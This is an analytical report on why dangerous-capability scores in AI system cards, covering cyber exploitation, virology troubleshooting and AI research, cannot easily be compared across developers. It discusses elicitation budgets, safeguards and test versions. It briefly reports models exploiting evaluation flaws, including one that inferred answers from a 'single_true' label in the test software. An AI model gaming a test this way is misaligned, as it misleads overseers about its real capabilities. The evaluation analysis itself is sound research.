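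| CyberGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | Neowin |
| CyberGym | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Neowin |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | Neowin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | AISI; cyber safeguards off |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. All 12 were on the same network, so they show that the model can break into that network reliably. Success on a dozen different networks would be better evidence that it can handle a variety of targets.

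Time limits can change a ranking even between two models from the same company. Mowshowitz observed in *Claude Opus 5* that the comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym depends on whether the models get two hours or six. Another company's score from a run of a different length would be hard to compare with either result.

Safeguards make an even larger difference for Anthropic's paired models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has filters that detect cyber requests and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI must choose between the Mythos 5 results, which show what someone who stole the model could do with it, and the Fable 5 results, which show the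 capabilities available to the public.

### AI research

The companies judge the automation of AI research partly by test scores and partly by how AI affects their own research and development. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra has High self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its researchers and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of it.

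OpenAI's verdict is about what a model can do, while Anthropic's second finding and Google's are about whether research has sped up. A model could be a very good research engineer and still have little effect on the overall pace of research if experiments must wait for computing power or human review. All three statements could therefore be true of equally capable models, so OpenAI's verdict doesn't necessarily mean that Astra is ahead of its rivals.

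Anthropic and OpenAI also each use a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic calls its version the Anthropic ECI, and OpenAI calls its version the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. In June, Anthropic used its index to check whether Mythos 5 had departed from the long-term trend. It had, by about as much as the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic took as evidence against a compounding acceleration.

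Anthropic cites testing by METR, an outside evaluator, as consistent with its own conclusion on Opus 5.5, and its card includes METR's summary. METR (2026) asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access for ten working days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of rated arguments.

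METR evaluated Opus 5.5 without pay and wrote the first draft of the text, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, so the evaluation supports Anthropic's general account of the model more than its formal verdict. OpenAI used different tests to reach its verdict on Astra, so METR's work on Opus 5.5 can't show which model is better at research.

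### How many tests the companies share

At least three test names appear in the published results of both OpenAI and Anthropic: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AAV capsid packaging prediction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists the first two among its five cyber tests. The count does not cover other developers.

The tests may overlap more than their names suggest. Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI has a test of virology troubleshooting, so some of the questions could be the same. But matching names can also exaggerate the overlap, since the AAV tests, for instance, might use different data or score predictions differently.

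None of the three pairs is known to meet the conditions for a controlled comparison. ExploitBench is the best documented, and its results vary in budget, scoring and access. A match could be confirmed without new testing if both companies published their settings and the settings agreed.

### When a developer prints a rival's score

A table that puts two companies' models in adjacent columns often combines results from different testers, so it may not be a controlled comparison. Anthropic explained in its June card that its figures for other developers' models generally came from those developers or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. When Anthropic copies a figure from OpenAI, each company has tested its own model in its own way.

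In the CyberGym scores that Neowin printed, GPT-5.5-Cyber led Mythos 5 by 1.8 percentage points. A gap that small could result entirely from one model having more time or a better harness. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 3.8-point lead over the ordinary GPT-5.5 is easier to attribute to its specialization, provided OpenAI tested both versions the same way.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warned that results from its earlier cards were generally not directly comparable with its new safety results, because policies, graders and data had changed. The card's figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The warning appears beside tests of how safely models respond, but the same problem arises in any test whose grader or data changes. Competitors have even more reason than OpenAI to be cautious about reusing its earlier numbers.

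Figures can also change after publication. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publishing the card, because it had set up the first evaluation incorrectly. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, including several charts mislabeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The labels indicate whether the safeguards were on. Anyone who had already copied the figures into a comparison would have had to recheck them.

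### Length and coverage

Anthropic writes the longest cards. Its June card is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, from the spring, describes OpenAI's cards as much shorter than Anthropic's. Google's reports used to be shorter still. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages for that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which left out some results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report is much longer, at more than 90 pages.

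A card's total length is a poor guide to how much it says about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's cards also cover subjects such as the model's welfare, its political even-handedness and its performance on ordinary benchmarks. The biology and chemistry part of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card takes up 16 pages, by Turner's page numbers, and Google's chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks takes up about 12. The whole documents differ in length much more than these sections do.

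Google devotes about seven pages to cyber and a full chapter of about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behavior in harmful ways. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, along with cyber and weapons risks, but does not list AI research among its three dual-use capabilities. OpenAI's three tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic tests whether a helpful-only version of its model can plan and run a covert influence campaign, but places that test under agent safety.

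The documents also cover outside testing differently. Google has a section on independent testing in each of its three chapters on misuse. Anthropic says it ran most of its June evaluations in-house, with outsiders contributing to particular risk areas. Google's more regular coverage does not by itself make its results more reliable, because readers can learn little from a section heading about how much access the outsiders had.

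A company's conclusions can affect how much it discloses. Anthropic said in June that when a model passes a threshold and the company believes its safeguards keep the risk low, it may go into less detail about whether the model really passed. This is reasonable for Anthropic's own decision, since the safeguards are already in place. But once the company has accepted that a model has an ability, the card may contain less evidence about it, and that is when outsiders have most reason to compare the model with its rivals.

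## How much undisclosed elicitation can move a score

The setup a developer chooses can change a model's score on hacking tests by more than the gap between rival models, but the same changes make almost no difference on some other tests. Someone comparing two system cards therefore needs to know which parts of the setup differed and how much those differences affect scores on that kind of test.

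### Harness and tools

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a long attack on a mock network, the record of commands and results exceeds that limit, and the model may lose a password it found hours earlier. Compaction helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's cyber ranges by replacing the older part of the record with a summary. If only some models benefit from compaction, a shared harness without it could change their ranking as well as lower their scores.

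Anthropic measured a simpler change in its July system card for Claude Opus 5. On ExploitBench, a model can capture up to 16 "flags" per trial, each marking a stage on the way to full control. Anthropic allowed 300 turns per trial and compared letting the model work without interruption with having the harness prompt it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full control. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 flags without these prompts and 10.14 with them.

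Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers substantially better than Opus 5 at exploiting flaws, led it by only 0.66 flags in the keep-trying version. If one company used the reminder and another didn't, the half-flag difference could nearly erase a gap of that size.

Time limits are also part of the harness. Anthropic used ExploitBench's standard harness but raised the limit on each run from 5 hours to 12 so that models would run out of turns before time. Another developer could keep the 5-hour limit and also correctly say that it used the standard harness.

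Outsiders may not know which setup suits a new model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* recommends prompting and harness patterns specific to that model, including for tasks it performs unattended. A tester who reuses a setup from Opus 5 may elicit less of Opus 5.5's capability.

No formula converts a score from one harness into a score from another, so a reader comparing scores needs to know each harness's tools, memory method, retry messages and time limits. If the developer publishes the harness, someone else can run a rival model in it.

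### Token budget

Researchers have measured the effect of the token budget more thoroughly than the effect of any other part of the setup. Much of the evidence comes from AISI, including tests on its mock corporate network "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The 59% figure is the largest gain AISI observed, so a reader can't use it to adjust another model's score.

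AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a similar experiment with the security company Irregular. Each organization raised the limits on some of its private hacking tasks far above the usual level, to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra budget than older ones.

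AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would report about 17%. If its danger level were 20%, the model would fall below it at 10 million tokens but exceed it at 50 million.

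McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the question beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with one harness, compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer. They also used AISI's data on two hacking tests, The Last Ones and a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model proves it has broken in by finding a hidden piece of text.

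| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
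| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and models differed widely. A small token budget is sometimes enough to measure a model's best performance, as it was on HealthBench. The hacking results are more worrying for anyone comparing system cards, because even 50 million tokens were too few to measure the best performance of any of the ten models on the capture-the-flag set.

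McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, partly because they could solve harder tasks. A company that keeps an old, small budget for consistency may therefore understate how much its latest model has improved.

Even when developers disclose a limit, some count output tokens, while others count turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues had to convert these limits to compare them, and estimated that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens. Their own token counts included both what the model read and what it wrote. In long agent tasks, a model may reread much of the earlier record at every turn, so a limit on total tokens can be far tighter than the same limit on output tokens.

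AISI uses different token budgets for different purposes. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI allows 2.5 million tokens when estimating how long a task models can complete, so that results stay comparable. This is one-fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. Comparing a model's result from one program with a rival's result from the other would be a mistake, even though AISI produced both.

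### Number of attempts

The calculation for the hypothetical Model B's ten tries works for any number of independent attempts. A model that solves a task with probability *p* per attempt fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

In mid-2025, OpenAI reported pass@12 on its capture-the-flag challenges and Anthropic reported pass@30 on its own, according to the Future of Life Institute. A weaker model scored at pass@30 can outscore a stronger one scored at pass@12.

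| | Success on one attempt | pass@12 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 10% | 72% | 96% |
| Weaker model | 5% | 46% | 79% |

If the stronger model's developer published pass@12 and the weaker model's developer published pass@30, readers would see 72% for the stronger model and 79% for the weaker one, even though the weaker model succeeds half as often per attempt. Comparing the two at the same *k* would show the stronger model ahead.

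As with Model B, a reader can't reliably convert an average over many tasks to a single-attempt rate, because extra attempts don't change the result on tasks that a model always or never solves. Three models could each succeed on 10% of single attempts but have very different success rates after 12 attempts.

| How the model's successes are spread | Average on one attempt | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
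| 10% chance on every task | 10% | 72% |
| 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 47% |
| Certain success on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |

Applying the formula in reverse to the second model's 47% gives a single-attempt rate of about 5%, half the true figure. The error is always an underestimate because the formula treats all tasks as equally hard, which gives the highest possible pass@k for a given average single-attempt rate.

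Developers could solve this by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task. If a model succeeded on 3 of 30 attempts at a task, a reader could calculate that 12 attempts drawn at random from the 30 would include at least one success with probability 1 − (18 × 17 × 16)/(30 × 29 × 28), or about 80%. Averaging these probabilities over all the tasks gives a fair estimate of pass@12 without any assumption about task difficulty.

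OpenAI scored its biology questions from the same period with another rule, consensus@32, which takes the most common of 32 answers. This can move a score in either direction. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the consensus will almost always be wrong, while the model would almost certainly get credit under pass@32.

By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting averages per attempt on several cyber tests, but its ExploitBench table still mixes measures. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 available flags, or 63%, but scored 70% on a measure based on three trials per flaw. The table also lists 99 complete exploits, although the test has only 41 flaws, because it counts repeat successes across two versions of the test, each with five trials per flaw. The success rate was therefore 99 in 410 trials, or 24%.

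Attempts within a single run need separate treatment, because a model can learn from its earlier failures. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for many cyberattacks, since an intruder can see whether a login worked. But someone following a model's advice on growing a virus may learn of a mistake only after weeks in the laboratory.

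### Reasoning setting

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. The settings have names such as "high", "xhigh" and "max", which don't mean the same thing at every company. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high". They allowed both 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and this limit is more informative than the setting names.

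More reasoning also uses up time and tokens faster, so under a tight limit it can lower a score. This is why Anthropic extended the time limit on ExploitBench. A reader needs to know both the reasoning setting and the time and token limits to tell how much work a model could do.

On some tasks, more effort may not help. Anthropic asked models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 produced all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, once at high effort and once at max. One run produced 17 unranked designs after the model abandoned part of the goal, and the other produced none. Both times, the model got stuck checking its own work. One run per setting is too few to show whether the setting mattered.

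The experiment also makes short tests harder to interpret, because a high score under favorable conditions for a few hours doesn't guarantee useful work over a day. Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this area, partly because of the protein-design result.

The number of agents can also affect a score. xAI describes Grok 4.20 as having multi-agent capabilities and offers it in two modes, one of them single-agent. Several agents can divide a task or check one another's answers, but they may also use more tokens, so anyone reporting a score for Grok 4.20 should state which mode produced it.

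### Extra training and model version

Someone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could train it further on a harmful task. The Future of Life Institute found no report of such training in OpenAI's or Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests in mid-2025, although both companies tested helpful-only models. Their scores therefore showed what the models could do without refusals, but not after a hostile expert had trained them for a particular task.

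The size of the missing effect is hard to estimate. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored slightly higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, but that gap is a rough guide at best because scores were already high, leaving little room for a larger gain. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so its scores don't show how much such training would add.

Developers also test several versions of a model during training. For its biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic ran multiple snapshots and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test. This is sensible for a company trying not to miss a danger, but it tends to favor lucky results. If four snapshots were equally capable and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score would average about 3 points above the true level. A developer that reported only its final version's score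 would not have this upward bias.

Outside testers face the same problem when a developer supplies a newer version. In AISI's early tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a later version under the same name completed it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a real improvement is more likely because the later version also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

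### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards can lower a model's score even on a test they aren't meant to affect. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out from Anthropic's own table that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench than its paired model, Mythos 5.1. The loss came from cyber safeguards, although by paddo's account the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

The difference can be large on hacking tests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5's filters redirect cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's ExploitBench results, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132. The same model could therefore look almost harmless or highly dangerous, depending on whether its filters were on. The November models are paired in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos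 5.2* (2026).

AISI tests maximum capability with developers' cyber filters switched off, which it describes as common practice. But a model with its filters off still has its training to refuse, whereas a helpful-only model has little or none. Two developers could therefore both report "safeguards off" and have very different refusal rates.

Test conditions can also vary within one system card. The Opus 5 card says that its tests include safeguards unless otherwise specified, but its biology tests also use a helpful-only version of the model, and its cyber tests run with production safeguards off. A reader who checked only the general statement would misinterpret both sets of results.

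A reader who knows how many tasks a model refused can set upper and lower bounds on its ability, as with the hypothetical Model A. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the model would have done on the refused tasks, which may be harder than the rest.

### What developers disclose

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and a separate one for cyber, each about a page long. The chapter on harmful manipulation has a short elicitation section, and the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has none. A page is enough to give the basic settings of a few tests, but not to describe a harness fully.

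Even so, separate sections on the subject are an improvement. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies and found that Google DeepMind did not mention tools, multiple attempts, or which version of the model it tested. It listed xAI as having reported no tests.

| Developer | Mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No details of tools, attempts or model version | General, cyber and manipulation sections on elicitation |
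| Anthropic | Tools for several tests; pass@30 on cyber challenges and pass@5 on a long virology task; helpful-only model | Harness, budget, trials and safeguards for some tests, but only part of this for others |
| OpenAI | Tools for several tests; pass@12 on cyber challenges, consensus@32 on biology questions and often pass@1 on self-improvement; helpful-only model | Access level for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench; a list of settings that outside testers should report |
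| xAI | No tests reported | A description of the method for each risk; two modes of operation |

Anthropic's Opus 5 card shows how much detail a developer can give without revealing anything hazardous. In a test of RNA design, each model had two hours of tool use, a million tokens, a graphics processor and eight attempts. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. It warned against comparing those results with the human baseline, because the human participants had seen no earlier attempts.

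Coverage is uneven even in that card. For ExploitGym, Anthropic gives results for two-hour and six-hour limits but no token budget. For CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, it gives the average success rate on nine challenges and says that safeguards were off, but doesn't say how many attempts or tokens each model had. For several biology tests, it refers readers to earlier system cards. Those cards may well include the details, but readers have to find the right one and trust that nothing important has changed.

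Published settings can also be wrong. Six days after releasing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section. Anyone who had tested a rival model with the original limit would have put it at an unfair disadvantage.

OpenAI recommends that outside testers report details such as the reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. If developers listed the same details beside every score in their own cards, they would fill most of these gaps, and readers could see which results are worth comparing.

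### Whether strongest elicitation is enough

One can reasonably argue that undisclosed differences in elicitation don't matter if every developer gets the best possible performance from its model. Two true maximums would be comparable even if the companies used different harnesses and budgets to reach them, just as two runners' best times are comparable even if they trained differently.

Developers report the best score they found before they stopped looking. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. Anthropic has more experience with its models than any outsider, but it still calls eliciting their maximum scientific usefulness a "challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers". A company may also be tempted to stop early to avoid the cost of stronger safeguards.

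If two equally capable models both followed the pattern in AISI's example, a developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would report 17%, while one that continued to 50 million would report 30%. Both developers could honestly describe their result as their strongest elicitation. A reader who didn't know the token budgets would conclude that the second model was much more dangerous. Differences in staff time would be even harder to detect, because developers are unlikely to disclose in their system cards how many weeks engineers spent improving the prompts.

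Outside testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an evaluator with limited access has little time to learn how to get the best results from a new model. METR, for example, had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, while Anthropic had been using the model throughout its development.

A more practical solution is to publish scores at many budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing performance as a curve and comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range. In the example above, a reader could see that both models scored the same at 10 million tokens. The curves would also show whether either developer had stopped testing while its model was still improving.

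This need not be expensive. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five runs of each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model. Newer models may cost more to test, and long cyber ranges certainly can, but $3,550 is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

AISI and Irregular also suggest a way to decide when to stop raising the token budget. The average cost per success tends to fall as the budget grows, because the model has time to finish more tasks, and then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. Testing up to the budget where this cost is lowest would give developers a common rule in place of their own judgment of how hard they had tried. The results might still understate what a state attacker could do, since it may be willing to pay far more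 than the lowest price for a successful attack.

A curve applies only to the harness that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve may reflect a poor setup as well as a limit of the model, even when every model uses the same setup. If two companies use different harnesses, their curves can show that one system does better than another for the same number of tokens, but not whether the difference comes from the model or the harness.

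## Whether tests with the same name are the same test

Tests with the same name can contain different questions. When they do, companies' scores are not comparable, even if the companies publish every detail of their harnesses and budgets. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, are the only evaluations that readers can easily compare across companies and over time. It lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) among the three most common in biology. But developers have used several versions of the VCT, and scores from different versions don't measure the same thing.

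### One virology test, several versions

SecureBio built the VCT to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. In spring 2025, OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro all included results from some version of the test.

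OpenAI and Google asked for a single answer to each question. Anthropic used the stricter format that SecureBio recommends, in which a model must select every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI and Google also used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports 350 questions in the early set, and the final set has 322.

OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in the single-answer format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares these scores with SecureBio's later results in the strict format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

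Guessing is part of the explanation. A model that picks one of five statements at random is right 1 time in 5. If it can select one or more, there are 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 possible selections, so a random one is right only 1 time in 31. The weaker model has more questions to guess on, so guessing helps it more and narrows the gap.

The single-answer format doesn't narrow the gap enough, however. Suppose every question has five statements, and a model either knows the full answer or guesses blindly. The strict scores would then mean that o3 knew about 42% of the answers and o1 about 33%. In the single-answer format they would have scored about 54% and 46%, a gap of 7 points instead of 9.

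Partial knowledge probably accounts for much of the rest. A model that recognizes one true statement, or can rule out a few false ones, may get full credit in the single-answer format and no credit in the strict one. Both models beat the scores this calculation predicts, o1 by about 13 points and o3 by about 5, which fits with o1 more often knowing only part of the answer. Chance and the different question sets may also have contributed. The easier format may also have been saturated already. A test can stop separating two models even when both score well below 100%, if neither can answer the remaining questions.

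Mixing the formats can reverse a ranking. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT scores, lists o3 at 44% and Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later, at 48%. If the site had used the 59% from OpenAI's card, o3 would have appeared to lead by 11 points.

Testers sometimes leave out the questions with images, which also changes the result. The GPT-5 system card from OpenAI includes SecureBio's results for several models. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the whole test and 46.0% on the text-only questions. For xAI's Grok 4, the card gives only a text-only score, 45.8%. The two models are nearly level on the text-only questions, but Grok 4 would seem to be more than 4 points ahead if its score were compared with GPT-5's score on the whole test.

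SecureBio has since released a second version, VCT-V2, with 279 questions. Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 52% on the 107 questions that need no image, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | Model and tester | Questions and format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, OpenAI | 350 questions, one answer each | 59% |
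| After April 2025 | o3, SecureBio | All true statements required | 44% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 322 questions, all true statements required | 52.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 322 questions, all true statements required | 55.8% |
| November 2026 | Beam, Reflection AI | 107 text-only questions from VCT-V2, all true statements required | 52% |

Beam and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the full first version, including images. Beam is probably the weaker of the two, since GPT-5 and o3 both did better when SecureBio left out the images. The change of version may matter less. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the first version and 57.7% on the second, though one model's scores aren't enough to show that the versions are equally hard for every model.

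OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test is almost certainly the VCT under another name. Its September 2026 system card describes 322 questions from SecureBio, marked the way SecureBio prefers.

### ProtocolQA and LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench is a collection of biology tests from the research organization FutureHouse, and developers choose different parts of it. In spring 2025, Google reported three: ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures; Cloning Scenarios, on copying and joining DNA; and SeqQA, on biological sequences. Anthropic reported those three plus FigQA, which tests whether a model can read scientific figures. OpenAI used only ProtocolQA.

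Readers can compare such results part by part, but not as a single LAB-Bench score. If a model scored 80% on each of the three shared parts and 60% on FigQA, its average would be 80% on the parts Google chose and 75% on the parts Anthropic chose. *LifeSciBench* mentions a successor, LABBench2, so readers will also have to check whether a company used the original test or the new one.

OpenAI changed the ProtocolQA questions themselves, turning 108 of them from multiple-choice into short-answer questions. Each question describes a published procedure with a serious error in it and the bad result that followed, and asks how to fix the procedure. A model can no longer find the right fix by comparing the options or guessing, so the test is harder and closer to real laboratory work. But a person or another model now has to judge whether each answer is close enough to the correct one. Scores on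 OpenAI's version can't be converted into scores on the original.

OpenAI announced this change clearly and gave its reasons. McCaslin and colleagues cite it as the kind of change that can improve a test, but that outsiders can follow only if the developer documents it well. OpenAI was less helpful about the VCT, naming the single-answer format without explaining how it might affect the result. In fairness, SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. Reflection AI went further and warned readers not to treat Beam's text-only score as a score on the whole test.

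### When a test becomes too easy

A test can lose its value to a developer well before models saturate it. Saturation means the developer needs harder questions to tell its next model from its last. In its September 2026 card, OpenAI wrote that TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, may be approaching saturation and that it might retire the test. GPT-6 Astra had scored only 48%, or 63% if refusals count as successes. Both figures are above the 36.4% that OpenAI treats as a warning level, so the test can no longer help show that a model is safely below that level. If OpenAI retires the test, readers will lose a comparison that might still show which of two companies' models is better.

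OpenAI's cyber tests changed almost completely in 17 months.

| System card | Cyber tests | Where the series breaks |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | More than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges; a cyber range with two scenarios | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Capture-the-flag challenges; a range with five scenarios | New scenarios, more trials on the easier ones, and no runs with solution code supplied |
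| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench and two internal tests | OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges and another test, CVE-Bench, as saturated |

In April 2025, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges when it had 12 attempts at each. In September 2026, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The two system cards have no cyber test in common, so readers can't tell from these scores how much better Astra is at hacking than o3.

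Even a smaller change, such as running more trials, can alter a score. In an earlier card, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had failed all 16 attempts at one of the range's easier scenarios. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran the agent on that scenario 30 times, and it succeeded once. One success in 30 gives a pass@12 of 12/30, so the score rose from 0% to 40% without any sign that the model had improved. OpenAI explained that the extra trials had caused the change. Even a model that succeeds once in 30 tries on average would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time.

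The new tests have also changed already. After publishing the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, OpenAI adjusted its ExploitBench scoring, which raised scores slightly. It also replaced SEC-Bench Pro's public grader, which could not reliably detect whether a model had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI disclosed both changes. OpenAI's ExploitBench score combines everything a model achieves in five attempts at each flaw, so Astra's 100% isn't comparable with the average of 10.14 flags per attempt that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.

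OpenAI's biology tests have changed less. It used the same number of ProtocolQA questions, 108, in the same short-answer format in April 2025 and September 2026. Its rewritten version of the test therefore gives a fairly steady measure of its own models, although the scores can't be compared with its rivals'. Refusals still complicate comparisons between OpenAI's models, because Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the biology tests.

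### What a harder test gains and loses

The case for replacing ExploitBench is strong. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and OpenAI found some evidence for its worry about memorized flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control of the target. OpenAI's internal version contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, and Astra still clearly outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on it.

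Outsiders can run ExploitBench themselves, but not OpenAI's private version. The private version also can't stay the same for long, because the flaws it uses date from June to August 2026 and a later model's training data may describe them. OpenAI would then have to collect new flaws, and scores from the two sets would not be strictly comparable even if the test kept its name.

Keeping the same test to make results comparable over time is worth little if the test is faulty. OpenAI used to ask models which of five proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. It then found that some versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI was already replacing the test, but reported its results a final time, with Astra at 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.6%.

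Replacing a test is reasonable when it can no longer distinguish between models or when it measures the wrong thing. There is less reason to replace a test like TroubleshootingBench, on which scores still have room to rise. A developer that wants to retire such a test could run it alongside its replacement for one or two releases, so readers can see how scores on the two relate.

### Re-running older models

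The best fix is to run older models on the new version of a test, as METR did for Time Horizon 1.1. OpenAI did the same on a smaller scale when it enlarged its cyber range, running o3 and ChatGPT agent on all five scenarios alongside GPT-5.

Re-running a test has limits even when the tester has full access. SecureBio's published VCT scores for o3 include both 44% and 42.0%, so a two-point gap between models may mean little. Old models may also need a new harness, and a tester who gives them an outdated one will exaggerate how much newer models have improved.

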